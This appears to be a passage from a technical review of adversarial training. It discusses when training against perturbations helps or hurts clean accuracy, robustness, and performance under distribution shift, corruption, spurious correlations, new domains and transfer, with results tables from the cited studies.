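The results are compatible because the guarantee covers the hardest data distributions, for which ordinary learning already needs many examples, while Schmidt and colleagues chose data on which ordinary learning is unusually easy, so the extra examples needed for robustness stand out. Linear classifiers with d inputs have a VC dimension of about d, far more than the √d examples in the Gaussian model.

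### A conflict that disappears with more data

These results concern robust accuracy. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) studied clean accuracy when the best possible predictor is also robust. This condition removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness in the examples of Tsipras and Zhang, where an attack could change the correct label.

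In their problem, the input is a number, usually a whole number but occasionally slightly above or below one. The correct output is the nearest whole number, and the training outputs include some noise. The correct outputs form a staircase when plotted, and a perturbation moves an input only within its own step. The staircase is therefore both the most accurate predictor and perfectly robust.

They fitted flexible curves with a penalty on complexity, and chose the best penalty strength separately for normal and adversarial training:

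- **With 40 training points**, normal training gave roughly a straight line, which passes close to the correct output at every whole number. Adversarial training had to make the curve flat around each training point and steep in between, and this more complicated curve generalised badly.
- **With 25,000 training points**, the training set included every whole number. The adversarially trained curve was then close to the true staircase and had a lower error than the normally trained one.

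Adding randomly perturbed points to the training set also raised the error on small samples. The cause is therefore the extra complexity needed to fit the perturbations, rather than the search for the worst one. The training problem was convex, so poor optimisation can't explain the result either.

Setting the height of the staircase's steps to zero reverses the effect. The correct output is then the same everywhere, and the robust predictor is a flat line. In this case, adversarial training had lower error than standard training at every sample size, because it made the fitted curve less sensitive to noise in the outputs.

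On CIFAR-10, adversarial training gave worse clean accuracy than normal training, but the gap shrank as Raghunathan and colleagues added training images. They extrapolated that enough data would close it. The adversarially trained network classified all its training images correctly, even under attack, so a lack of capacity to fit the data can't explain its lower test accuracy.

On MNIST, adversarial training gave a lower clean error than normal training, and the advantage was largest with the fewest training images. Tsipras and colleagues had reported a different result, which Raghunathan and colleagues attributed to how the networks were initialised. Schmidt and colleagues also usually found normal training better, so the benefit on MNIST seems to depend on the training set-up.

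#### Why correct extra examples can raise the error

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020), the same group treated perturbed inputs as extra training examples with correct outputs. They studied linear regression without noise, choosing, from the weights that fit all the examples, those with the smallest L2 norm.

Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 1) and the only training example is the input (0, 0, 1) with output 1. The smallest weights that fit it are (0, 0, 1), which are wrong only in the first weight. Now add the input (1, 1, 0) with its correct output, 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 1). The error in the first weight has halved, but the second weight, which was right, is now wrong by 0.5.

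Whether this helps depends on how much each input entry varies in new data. The table gives the mean squared error when the entries are independent and average zero:

| Variance of the first and second entries | Error without the extra example | Error with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 and 10 | 1 | 2.75 |

Adding one correct, noise-free example can nearly triple the error, because the preference for small weights spreads the correction equally over two directions, even though mistakes in one of them matter ten times as much. The extra examples can't raise the error if inputs vary equally in all directions, or if all the examples together determine every weight. Raghunathan and colleagues also proved that a large increase requires the true weights to be considerably larger than the ones normal training finds, just as the staircase is more complicated than the straight line.

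#### Using unlabelled data

The 2020 paper's remedy is robust self-training, which several groups had proposed to improve robust accuracy:

1. Train a model normally on the labelled examples.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a second model adversarially on both sets.

Training on the unlabelled inputs with the first model's labels keeps the second model close to an accurate predictor where the data lie. For linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the second model's clean error is never higher than the first's. In this setting, the second model's robust error also equals its clean error, the lowest robust error possible.

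They tested the method on CIFAR-10 at a max-norm radius of 8/255, using a WideResNet-28-10 and 500,000 unlabelled images:

| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step attack) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Normal self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Label-free robust penalty, as in VAT | Yes | 83.2% | 56.5% |
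| Robust self-training, adversarial | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training, TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Robust self-training recovered more than half of the clean accuracy that adversarial training had lost. It was still 4.6 points less accurate than normal self-training on the same images, so some conflict between robustness and clean accuracy remained. At smaller perturbation radii, robust self-training had higher clean accuracy than normal training without unlabelled images at every labelled sample size. Its improvement over adversarial training was about three times as large with few labels as with many.

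Adversarial training against rotations and shifts raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0% without unlabelled data, and robust self-training, which adds unlabelled data, raised it to 95.8%. Robust self-training helps when labels are scarce but unlabelled images are plentiful, so it offers little to someone who has only a few hundred images in total.

### When training against an attack makes a model less robust to it

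Adversarial training normally improves robust accuracy, even when it lowers clean accuracy. In *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) found exceptions for what they call directed attacks. These attacks reduce the information that identifies the class but leave the class recognisable, for example by darkening a bird in a photograph.

Their linear model has one informative entry, equal to +s or −s depending on the label, and d − 1 entries of pure Gaussian noise. The attack can change only the informative entry, by at most ε < s, so it never changes the correct label. They proved that the robust error of the maximum-margin classifier rises steadily with the training radius when there are fewer examples than noise entries.

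In such a small sample, the noise entries alone can separate the two classes. Adversarial training moves every example towards the true boundary along the informative entry, so that entry separates the training examples less well. The classifier's weight on the informative entry therefore shrinks relative to its weights on the noise, in proportion to s − ε. In the example of Tsipras and colleagues, adversarial training moved the weight from fragile features to a robust one, whereas here the feature under attack is the only one that carries information.

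Clarysse and colleagues split the robust error into two parts. The standard error is the clean error, and the susceptibility is the share of test inputs on which an attack can change the prediction, whether or not the prediction was right. The robust error is at most the sum of the two. With 10,000 entries, 50 training examples, s = 6, noise of standard deviation 1 and an attack radius of 5.5, their formula gives approximately these values:

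| | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 1% | 42% |
| Susceptibility | 42% | 15% |
| Robust error | 42% | 49% |

Adversarial training makes the predictions harder to change, but many more of them are wrong to begin with.

Experiments on images showed the same reversal. In one, a network pre-trained on ImageNet learned to tell water birds from land birds. When the attack changed the lighting on the bird, adversarial training raised the robust error with fewer than 200 training images and lowered it with more. When the attack added motion blur to the bird, adversarial training hurt slightly with 20 images but helped with 50. On CIFAR-10, training against small black squares placed over the image hurt with few images and helped with many.

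With 20 bird images, susceptibility fell slightly while the standard error rose by more, as in the linear model. Early stopping did not remove the problem. In the experiments with black squares, searching more thoroughly for the worst position during training increased the final robust error. By contrast, a weak training attack causes catastrophic overfitting.

### Small training sets on which it helped

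The best evidence for a benefit comes from gradient penalties, which approximate adversarial training with a small radius. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, trained networks on 2,000 randomly chosen images and repeated each experiment ten times with different images. They compared three penalties:

- **Loss gradient:** the squared L2 gradient penalty described earlier, computed by double backpropagation.
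- **Random scores:** the same penalty, but on the gradient of a random combination of the class scores instead of the loss. This penalises the network's overall sensitivity and not only its sensitivity in the worst direction.
- **Confidence:** a penalty on very confident predictions, which involves no perturbation.

| Penalty | MNIST accuracy, 2,000 images | CIFAR-10 accuracy, 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|
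| None | 97.39% | 55.63% |
| Loss gradient | 97.89% | 57.45% |
| Random scores | 97.79% | 59.24% |
| Confidence | 97.57% | 58.30% |

On MNIST, the gradient penalties also improved accuracy more than weight decay did. Weight decay raised it from 97.25% to 97.40%, while the loss-gradient penalty without weight decay raised it to 97.95%. On CIFAR-10, the penalty that doesn't look for a worst direction gave the best result, but the ranking of the three penalties is uncertain because the standard deviations across runs were 1.5 to 2.1 points.

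The benefit shrank as the training set grew, but it was still visible with 20,000 MNIST images. On the full CIFAR-10 training set with data augmentation, the loss-gradient penalty raised accuracy from 93.71% to at most 94.14%, in single runs.

Varga and colleagues chose the penalty strengths for MNIST on 10,000 held-out images, five times as many as they trained on. Having so many held-out images matters most for the loss-gradient penalty, which weakens as the network fits its training data and needs careful tuning. On MNIST, accuracy rose with this penalty's strength up to a point and then collapsed.

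A gradient penalty acts only at the training inputs, so a network could satisfy it with a step-like curve that is flat at those inputs and steep everywhere else. Varga and colleagues tested this by fitting a network to 100 noisy points from a sine curve. The penalty made the fitted curve smoother everywhere, and a well-chosen strength cut the test error to a tenth. Training did not find the step-like curve, although the network could represent it.

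Margin losses have also brought gains on small training sets, as have VAT with few labels and SAM in fine-tuning. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) reports a gain of about one percentage point on clean test data after adding adversarial examples to two physics training sets. It used deliberately reduced versions of both sets, because adversarial examples can lower clean accuracy once a model has enough data.

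#### Text with 16 examples per class

*Embedding Hallucination for Few-Shot Language Fine-tuning* (Jian, Gao and Vosoughi, 2022) tested FreeLB and SMART on far smaller training sets than the earlier comparisons, with only 16 examples per class. The study fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on five random samples of each task. Its proposed method, EmbedHalluc, trains a generator to produce artificial sentence embeddings for each class and adds them to the training data.

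| Task | Normal fine-tuning | FreeLB | SMART | EmbedHalluc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 76.8 | 78.5 | 83.6 | 82.6 |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 36.0 | 31.6 | 34.2 | 39.7 |
| Inference (MNLI) | 41.6 | 40.8 | 39.1 | 48.0 |
| Inference, other text types (MNLI-mm) | 42.7 | 42.1 | 40.0 | 49.7 |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 55.3 | 58.2 | 55.5 | 60.2 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 59.2 | 62.4 | 56.5 | 64.6 |
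| Inference (RTE) | 52.9 | 52.3 | 49.2 | 53.4 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 76.3 | 76.8 | 77.1 | 78.7 |

The scores are accuracies, except for a correlation on CoLA and an F1 score on MRPC. FreeLB beat normal fine-tuning on four of the eight tasks, and SMART did so on three. EmbedHalluc beat normal fine-tuning on all eight and scored below an adversarial method only on SST-2, where SMART did better. Most standard deviations were between 3 and 10 points, so few of the individual differences are reliable. The comparison also favours EmbedHalluc somewhat, because Jian and colleagues tuned its settings but ran SMART with its defaults.

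Still, neither adversarial method gave a consistent benefit. SMART's penalty keeps the model's predictions stable around each example, which helps little when those predictions are barely better than chance, as they were on RTE. The artificial embeddings add variety to the training set, whereas a small perturbation of an existing sentence gives the model almost no information about how other sentences in the class differ from it.

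### Overfitting to the attacks

Even a dataset that is large enough for normal training can be too small for adversarial training. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, showed this by following the robust test error through training. On CIFAR-10 it reached its lowest value, 43.2%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% while the robust training loss kept falling. Normally trained networks rarely get worse in this way. The table gives errors under max-norm attacks:

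| Dataset | Radius | Lowest robust test error | Robust test error at the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Stopping early avoided most of the damage. Holding out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images was enough to choose the stopping point. On a smaller network, this gave a robust error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best checkpoint chosen on the test set. Early stopping also removed the apparent advantage of newer methods. Ordinary adversarial training, stopped early, reached a robust error of 42.3%, compared with the 43.4% reported for TRADES with the same network and attack.

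Other regularisers did not replace early stopping. At the end of training, the same smaller network had a robust error of 55.2% with the best L2 weight decay, 53.0% with L1 weight decay, 49.1% with mixup and 48.8% with cutout, which blanks out part of each image. Regularisation strong enough to stop the overfitting also kept the network from learning enough. Ghiasi and colleagues' adaptive weight decay later did better than weight decay with a fixed coefficient.

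Only extra data clearly improved on early stopping. With 500,000 additional images labelled by a normally trained classifier, the lowest robust error was 40.2%. Larger networks also reached lower robust errors, although they overfitted too. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists several later explanations of robust overfitting, including the influence of particular subsets of adversarial examples. The benefit of extra data is good evidence that a shortage of examples is at least part of the cause of this overfitting.

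#### When overfitting is harmless

A model can also fit its attacked training examples almost perfectly and still do well on new ones. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, derived conditions for this in a simplified vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and uses attention to decide how much weight each patch gets. In their data, one patch contains a signal vector of length S that identifies the class. The other patches contain Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of d entries. The signal-to-noise ratio is

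SNR = S/(σ√d).

With N training examples and perturbations of radius τ on each patch, there are three cases:

- **Small radius.** If τ is at most of order S divided by the logarithm of the attention layer's width, attention learns to favour the signal patch almost as in normal training. Overfitting is harmless if N × SNR² is at least some constant.
- **Moderate radius.** Above that level but below S, the perturbations stop attention from learning. Every patch keeps about the same weight, and the transformer behaves like a linear model. N × SNR² must then be at least of order one divided by the target training loss, which is a much stricter condition.
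- **Large radius.** If τ is S or more, the attacker can erase the signal, and every classifier has a robust error of at least 25%.

Halving the signal-to-noise ratio therefore quadruples the number of examples needed. In the first two cases, the robust test error is at most exp(−C·d·SNR²·(1 − τ/S)²) for some constant C. This bound rises as the radius τ approaches the signal strength S.

Zhang and colleagues trained small transformers on 2 to 22 artificial examples. The boundary between high and low test accuracy followed a curve on which N × SNR² is constant, as the theory predicts. They found similar boundaries on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet after adding controlled noise to the images. But the signal-to-noise ratio of ordinary photographs is hard to measure, so the condition doesn't predict whether a given dataset will overfit harmfully. The bounds also don't compare adversarial with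 normal training, so they don't show that the perturbations improve clean accuracy.

### What decides the direction

The effect on clean accuracy depends mainly on whether the function that resists the perturbations is simpler or more complicated than the one normal training would find. If it is simpler, as with a flat target, adversarial training removes sensitivity to noise, which is greatest when the sample is small. If it is more complicated, a few examples can't determine its shape. Digits usually seem to fit the first case and photographs at a radius of 8/255 the second, although a light gradient penalty helped on photographs too.

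The effect on robust accuracy depends on how the attack relates to the signal. Adversarial training can improve robust accuracy when the perturbations mostly exploit fragile or irrelevant features, because the model learns to suppress them. If the perturbations instead weaken the only informative feature, training pushes a small-sample model towards fitting noise, and the harm grows as the perturbation radius approaches the size of the signal.

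Adversarial training can help where it would otherwise hurt if unlabelled data are available and a normally trained model is already accurate enough to label them. All of these methods are hard to tune when labelled data are scarce, because the right strength depends on the problem and a validation set uses up labelled examples.

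## Does it help when the test data differ from the training data?

Worst-case training improves performance under some kinds of distribution shift and harms it under others. In image classifiers, adversarial training with a small radius raises accuracy on noisy images, and the resulting features often transfer well to new tasks. But it lowers accuracy on images with fog or altered contrast, and it can make a classifier rely more on misleading backgrounds. SAM has usually raised accuracy on new domains by a few percentage points, though some of these comparisons were poorly controlled.

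### Shifts inside and outside the guarantee

Test data can differ from training data in several ways:

- Corruption, such as noise, blur or fog, damages an image but leaves its content the same.
- A new domain shows the same classes in another style or setting, such as sketches after training on photographs.
- Changed group proportions can turn a useful correlation into a misleading one. In Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, 95% of the training images show water birds over water or land birds over land. Only half of the test images do, so a classifier that learned to recognise backgrounds fails on many of them.
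- A new task has different classes, and the model must learn them from new labelled examples.

The guarantee that adversarial training aims for covers very few of the ways test data can differ from training data. By the earlier Wasserstein result, a low worst-case loss at radius ε guarantees a low loss only on test sets made by moving each example by at most ε and keeping its label.

Most real shifts are much larger than the perturbations used in training. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the image by an L2 distance of about 5.5. A max-norm perturbation of radius 8/255 moves it by at most about 1.7. Replacing the background changes an image even more, and a new set of classes is not a perturbation. Any benefit on such shifts is a side effect of the training, so only experiments can show whether there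 is one.

### Corrupted images

#### Adversarial examples and errors in noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that adversarial examples and mistakes on noisy images both occur because the inputs a model gets wrong lie close to ordinary images.

Their argument starts with a linear classifier and an image that it labels correctly. Suppose Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ makes the classifier wrong on a share μ of noisy copies of the image. The decision boundary is then −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the image, where Φ⁻¹(μ) is the value below which a standard Gaussian variable falls with probability μ. For an error rate of 1%, this value is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the boundary is 0.23 away. At that noise level, noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image are about 5.5 away from the original. So when random noise causes errors 1%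 of the time, the smallest change that causes an error is more than 20 times shorter than the typical noise.

Ford and colleagues checked whether networks behave like linear classifiers. For each test image, they compared the noise level that produced a 1% error rate with the distance to the nearest mistake that a projected gradient attack could find. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most images lay close to the line predicted for a linear classifier. The adversarially trained network departed most from that line, and its mistakes were further away than predicted.

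A second argument does not assume linearity. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a classifier gets a share μ < 1/2 of the noisy copies wrong, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a mistake. A classifier can therefore resist attacks on noisy images only if it makes almost no mistakes on them. The theorem covers attacks that start from a noisy image, but attacks normally start from a clean one.

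If the two problems are linked, adversarial training should also help with noise. Ford and colleagues tested this on 15 kinds of corruption from CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 counterpart of ImageNet-C. They compared a normally trained network, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and a network trained on images with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation up to 0.1. The table shows some of their accuracies:

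| Corruption | Normal training | Adversarial training | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Pixelation | 74.0% | 85.3% | 89.0% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Average of all 15 | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

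Adversarial training raised accuracy on eight of the fifteen corruptions and lowered it on the other seven. It helped with every kind of noise and three of the five kinds of blur. The losses were small except on fog, contrast and brightness. At the highest severity, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 55.3% on contrast and from 76.6% to 44.2% on fog. Training with random noise did as well on average, but it gained more on the noise corruptions and lost more on contrast and some blurs.

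Adversarial training can also make a network less robust to random noise. On MNIST, it lowered accuracy under Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3 from 96.9% to 78.2%. The network had apparently learned to threshold pixels, as in earlier experiments by Schmidt and colleagues, and thresholding protects only against small perturbations.

#### A smaller radius works better

Studies have disagreed about whether adversarial training helps with image corruptions. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that max-norm adversarial training can strongly reduce robustness on ImageNet-C, especially to fog and contrast. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) points out that such studies tested published networks without adjusting the training radius.

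On the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, a ResNet-18 reached 74.5% accuracy with normal training, 82.7% with adversarial training at a max-norm radius of 1/255, and 73.8% at the usual 8/255. A larger radius lowers accuracy on clean images, and accuracy on corrupted images falls with it. The next table gives results at the best radius for each norm, including results on ImageNet-100, which contains every tenth class of ImageNet.

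| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, corrupted | ImageNet-100, clean | ImageNet-100, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.1% | 74.6% | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| Adversarial, max norm | 93.3% | 82.7% | 86.5% | 47.7% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 86.3% | 48.4% |

The gain was 8 to 9 points on small images but less than a point on large ones. AdvProp's improvements on ImageNet-C suggest that larger gains are possible on full-size photographs. L2 adversarial training also brought the network's confidence closer to its accuracy on corrupted images from both datasets.

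Training with well-chosen random noise did better still on CIFAR-10-C. When Kireev and colleagues added noise to every training image, the network did best at about the noise level used in training and worse at lower or higher levels. Its accuracy on corrupted images was 80.5%. Adding noise to only half of each batch largely fixed this and raised the accuracy to 85.0%, above the best adversarial result. However, the test includes noise as one of its corruption types, which favours training on noise. A gradient penalty had a limited effect, so the first-order account of adversarial training doesn't explain why it helps here.

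#### Why fog and contrast are different

One explanation concerns spatial frequency, which is high for changes between neighbouring pixels, such as fine texture, and low for gradual changes across an image. Noise and blur mostly affect high frequencies. According to *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021), training on perturbed images protects models against these corruptions by making them rely less on high frequencies. Fog and changes in contrast mostly affect low frequencies, which contain most of the information in a photograph.

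A model can't easily learn to ignore low frequencies, so adding noise that matches a low-frequency corruption is not enough to fix it. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that training on random noise with the same frequency statistics as fog reduced accuracy from 96.1% to 90.9% on the mildest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% on the most severe.

### Misleading correlations

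A core feature, such as the shape of a bird, is part of what defines a class. A spurious feature, such as the water behind the bird, tends to occur with the class but doesn't define it. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) found in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training often increases reliance on spurious features. One might expect it to reduce that reliance, because it made models drop fragile features in the example of Tsipras and colleagues.

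Suppose a core feature and a spurious feature both equal the output y in the training data. A linear model can predict y with the weights (1, 0), which use only the core feature, or (0.5, 0.5), which use both. An L2 attack of radius ε can shift the first model's prediction by ε but the second model's by only 0.71ε, because it has to split its perturbation between both features. Adversarial training therefore favours the second model. If the sign of the spurious feature then reverses in the test data, the first model still predicts y, but the second always predicts 0.

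A max-norm attack can shift both models' predictions by ε, so training against it favours neither. If the spurious feature has a larger scale, say 3y, the weights (0, 1/3) predict y perfectly and the attack can shift the prediction by only ε/3, so training favours the spurious feature. Moayeri and colleagues found the same pattern when they solved the adversarial regression problem for correlated Gaussian features. L1 and L2 attacks increased reliance on spurious features, while max-norm attacks did so only when the spurious features had a larger scale than the core ones.

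They then tested 20 ResNets adversarially trained on ImageNet, half with L2 perturbations and half with max-norm ones. The test images came from ImageNet-9, in which objects are pasted onto backgrounds from either the same class or a random class. Nine of the ten L2 networks and five of the ten max-norm networks lost more accuracy on random backgrounds than a normally trained network did. A ResNet-50 trained at an L2 radius of 5 lost 18.9% of its accuracy on random backgrounds, compared with 9.7% for a normally trained one.

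They found a similar difference on unmodified photographs. ObjectNet shows household objects from unusual angles and in unusual places, and the adversarially trained networks lost more accuracy on it than their lower ImageNet accuracy would predict. On ImageNet-C, whose corruptions affect objects and backgrounds alike, their accuracy stayed in proportion to their ImageNet accuracy. This supports the spurious-features explanation, although ObjectNet's unusual angles may also contribute to the drop.

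#### When max-norm perturbations help

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, looked for conditions under which perturbations reduce reliance on spurious features. In their model, each example has a label of +1 or −1 and two Gaussian features. The core feature's mean always has the same sign as the label. The spurious feature's mean has the same sign as the label with probability ζ and the opposite sign otherwise. A feature's separability is the square of the number of standard deviations between its mean and zero, so a more separable feature is easier to learn from.

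Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the perturbations change along with the model. They used a simpler procedure instead:

1. Find the best linear classifier for the clean training data.
2. Perturb every training example once against this classifier.
3. Find the best linear classifier for the perturbed data.
4. Compare the two classifiers on clean test data with ζ = 0.5, where the spurious feature carries no information about the label.

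The calculations used a perturbation radius of 0.01 and feature means between 0.5 and 3. When the correlation between the spurious feature and the label was moderate, max-norm perturbations raised test accuracy over a wide range of separabilities. When the correlation was very strong, they raised it only if the core feature was more separable than the spurious one. L2 perturbations gave no consistent improvement. Both kinds of perturbation could lower test accuracy when the correlation was very strong and the spurious feature was more separable.

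A rough calculation with the feature averages suggests why. Suppose that, for examples labelled +1, the core feature has a mean of 1 and the spurious feature has a mean of 2 when it agrees with the label and −2 when it does not. If the spurious feature agrees in 60% of examples, it averages 0.4. A max-norm perturbation of 0.1 then lowers the core feature's average by 10% and the spurious feature's by 25%, so training moves weight towards the core feature. If the spurious feature agrees in 95% of examples, it averages 1.8 and loses only about 6%, so training moves weight towards the spurious feature instead. An L2 perturbation changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so it doesn't give the core feature the same advantage.

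Experiments with linear classifiers on artificial data matched the calculations, both with the simpler procedure and with standard adversarial training, although L2 perturbations raised accuracy at a few isolated settings, which the group attributed to chance. The group did not test real images, where separability is hard to measure, so the result can't yet be used to predict whether adversarial training will help on a given dataset. But it agrees with the mixed results for max-norm networks on ImageNet-9.

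#### Rare classes

Class proportions can also differ between training and test data. A network trained on many examples of some classes and few of others tends to be overconfident about the common ones. *Taming the Long Tail* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses larger perturbations for rare classes and smaller ones for common classes, which moves the decision boundary away from the rare classes. It reports better robust accuracy and a better balance between classes. Adjusting the perturbation size by class can therefore partly correct for class proportions, though the method's main aim is resistance to attack.

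### New domains

#### Making examples from an imagined domain

Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, adapted adversarial training to large changes in style. They measured a perturbation's size by how far it moves the output of the network's last hidden layer rather than by how much it changes the pixels. Adding colour to a grey image changes many pixels but may change this output very little.

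For an original input x₀ with label y, the method looks for the input x that maximises

L(x, y) − (γ/2)‖z(x) − z(x₀)‖₂²,

where z is the output of the last hidden layer and γ sets the cost of moving away. Training alternates between two phases:

1. Train the network on the current dataset for a while.
2. Take a sample of examples, move each one uphill on this objective by gradient ascent, and add the results to the dataset with their original labels.

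Each round starts from the examples made in the previous one, so the dataset gradually spreads away from the original domain. Because the distance to the test domain is unknown, Volpi and colleagues trained several networks with different values of γ and, for each test image, used the network whose prediction had the highest confidence.

They also derived what the method penalises when γ is large. To first order, it adds a term proportional to 1/γ times the squared distance between the correct class's last-layer weight vector and the average of all the classes' weight vectors, weighted by their predicted probabilities. With two classes, this distance is the probability of the wrong class times the distance between the two weight vectors. Unlike weight decay, the penalty therefore fades as the network becomes confident in the right answer.

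The method improved accuracy on unseen domains in digit recognition and in labelling the parts of scenes across seasons and weather. Its protection depends on the network's features, because the search for perturbations penalises large changes in the last hidden layer's activations. The search therefore tends to avoid a harmless change of style if it alters those activations a lot.

#### SAM on new domains

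SAM perturbs the weights, so it needs no assumption about how the inputs will change. Schapiro and Zhao (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, trained small networks on one domain and tested them on another. They compared the Adam optimiser with SAM and seven of its variants:

| Test domain | Adam | SAM | Best of the eight |
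|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits rotated by 60 degrees | 25.3% | 26.1% | 27.2% |
| MNIST digits with 1 added to every pixel | 85.0% | 93.9% | 96.5% |
| Forest types, sites furthest from water | 69.8% | 72.3% | 73.6% |
| School portraits, most recent years | 86.4% | 87.8% | 90.8% |

SAM was on average 3.4 points better than Adam, mostly because of the large gain on brightened digits. The gain on rotated digits was smaller than the variation between runs, and no method came close to solving that task. SAM used Adam for its updates with a learning rate of 0.01, while plain Adam used 0.001, so some of the gain may come from the learning rate. The last column uses the method with the highest test accuracy on each dataset, which overstates what someone could achieve without labels from the new domain.

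DomainBed is a standard collection of datasets that each contain several domains. One of the datasets, VLCS, combines four sets of photographs. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (2024) found that SAM beat ordinary stochastic gradient descent on all four, by 0.3 to 2.8 points and by 1.5 on average. The gains on two other datasets, PACS and OfficeHome, were similar.

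A carefully tuned baseline is important in these tests. Moayeri and colleagues note that, in comprehensive evaluations, methods designed for distribution shift have made only marginal gains over ordinary training. Wang and colleagues, who developed LE-SAM, used ERM++, an improved version of ordinary training, as their baseline. They trained on a single domain and tested on the others. LE-SAM beat SAM by an average of 2.18 points on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and by 0.84 points on VLCS. These figures compare two ways of perturbing the weights and don't measure what either adds to ERM++.

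The theory gives little help in predicting the gains. Schapiro and Zhao derived a sharpness-based bound on the error in a new domain. When a model adapts step by step through intermediate domains, their bound is asymptotically no better than an existing one without SAM. SAM still improved on Adam in that setting, but by only 0.82% on average. Andriushchenko and colleagues had also found that sharper models often did better on shifted versions of the ImageNet test set, so flatness does not reliably indicate that a model will do well on shifted data.

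### Transfer to a new task

Adversarial training on one task can improve accuracy on another, even though it lowers accuracy on the first. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained networks on ImageNet with and without L2 perturbations, then reused them on 12 other image datasets. They either froze each network and trained only a new linear classifier on its features, or fine-tuned all the weights. The table shows the accuracy of the best normal and the best adversarially trained ("robust") network on some of the datasets:

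| Dataset | Frozen, normal | Frozen, robust | Fine-tuned, normal | Fine-tuned, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| Aircraft | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Food | 65.7% | 69.3% | 88.6% | 89.1% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |

Over all 12 datasets, the robust networks were better by about 5 points with frozen features and by about 0.75 points with fine-tuning. Object detection and image segmentation also improved when training started from the best robust network. Salman and colleagues chose the radius for each dataset, which gave the robust networks one more setting to tune, but they used separate training runs to choose the radius and to make the final comparison.

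With one architecture, adversarial training at radius 3 lowered ImageNet accuracy from 73.7% to 56.8% but raised fine-tuned CIFAR-10 accuracy from 96.1% to 97.3%. Among networks trained at the same radius, however, those with higher ImageNet accuracy transferred better. Salman and colleagues concluded that robustness and accuracy each help transfer, although increasing one tends to reduce the other. Robust networks transferred better as they got wider, while normally trained ones levelled off or got worse.

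The best radius was 3 for CIFAR-10 and 1 for CIFAR-100, but roughly ten times smaller for the other datasets. Salman and colleagues suspected that image resolution explained the difference, since enlarging a small image spreads its details over many pixels, so a perturbation of fixed length matters less. When they shrank all the datasets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again, accuracy on every dataset varied with the radius almost as it did for the CIFAR datasets. Tasks that depend on fine detail therefore seem to need a smaller radius.

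Robust features may be most useful when the new task has few examples. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) compared a robust ImageNet network adapted to CIFAR with robust networks trained on CIFAR from scratch. The transferred network had considerably better clean accuracy but was less robust. With very few training images per class, it was better on both measures.

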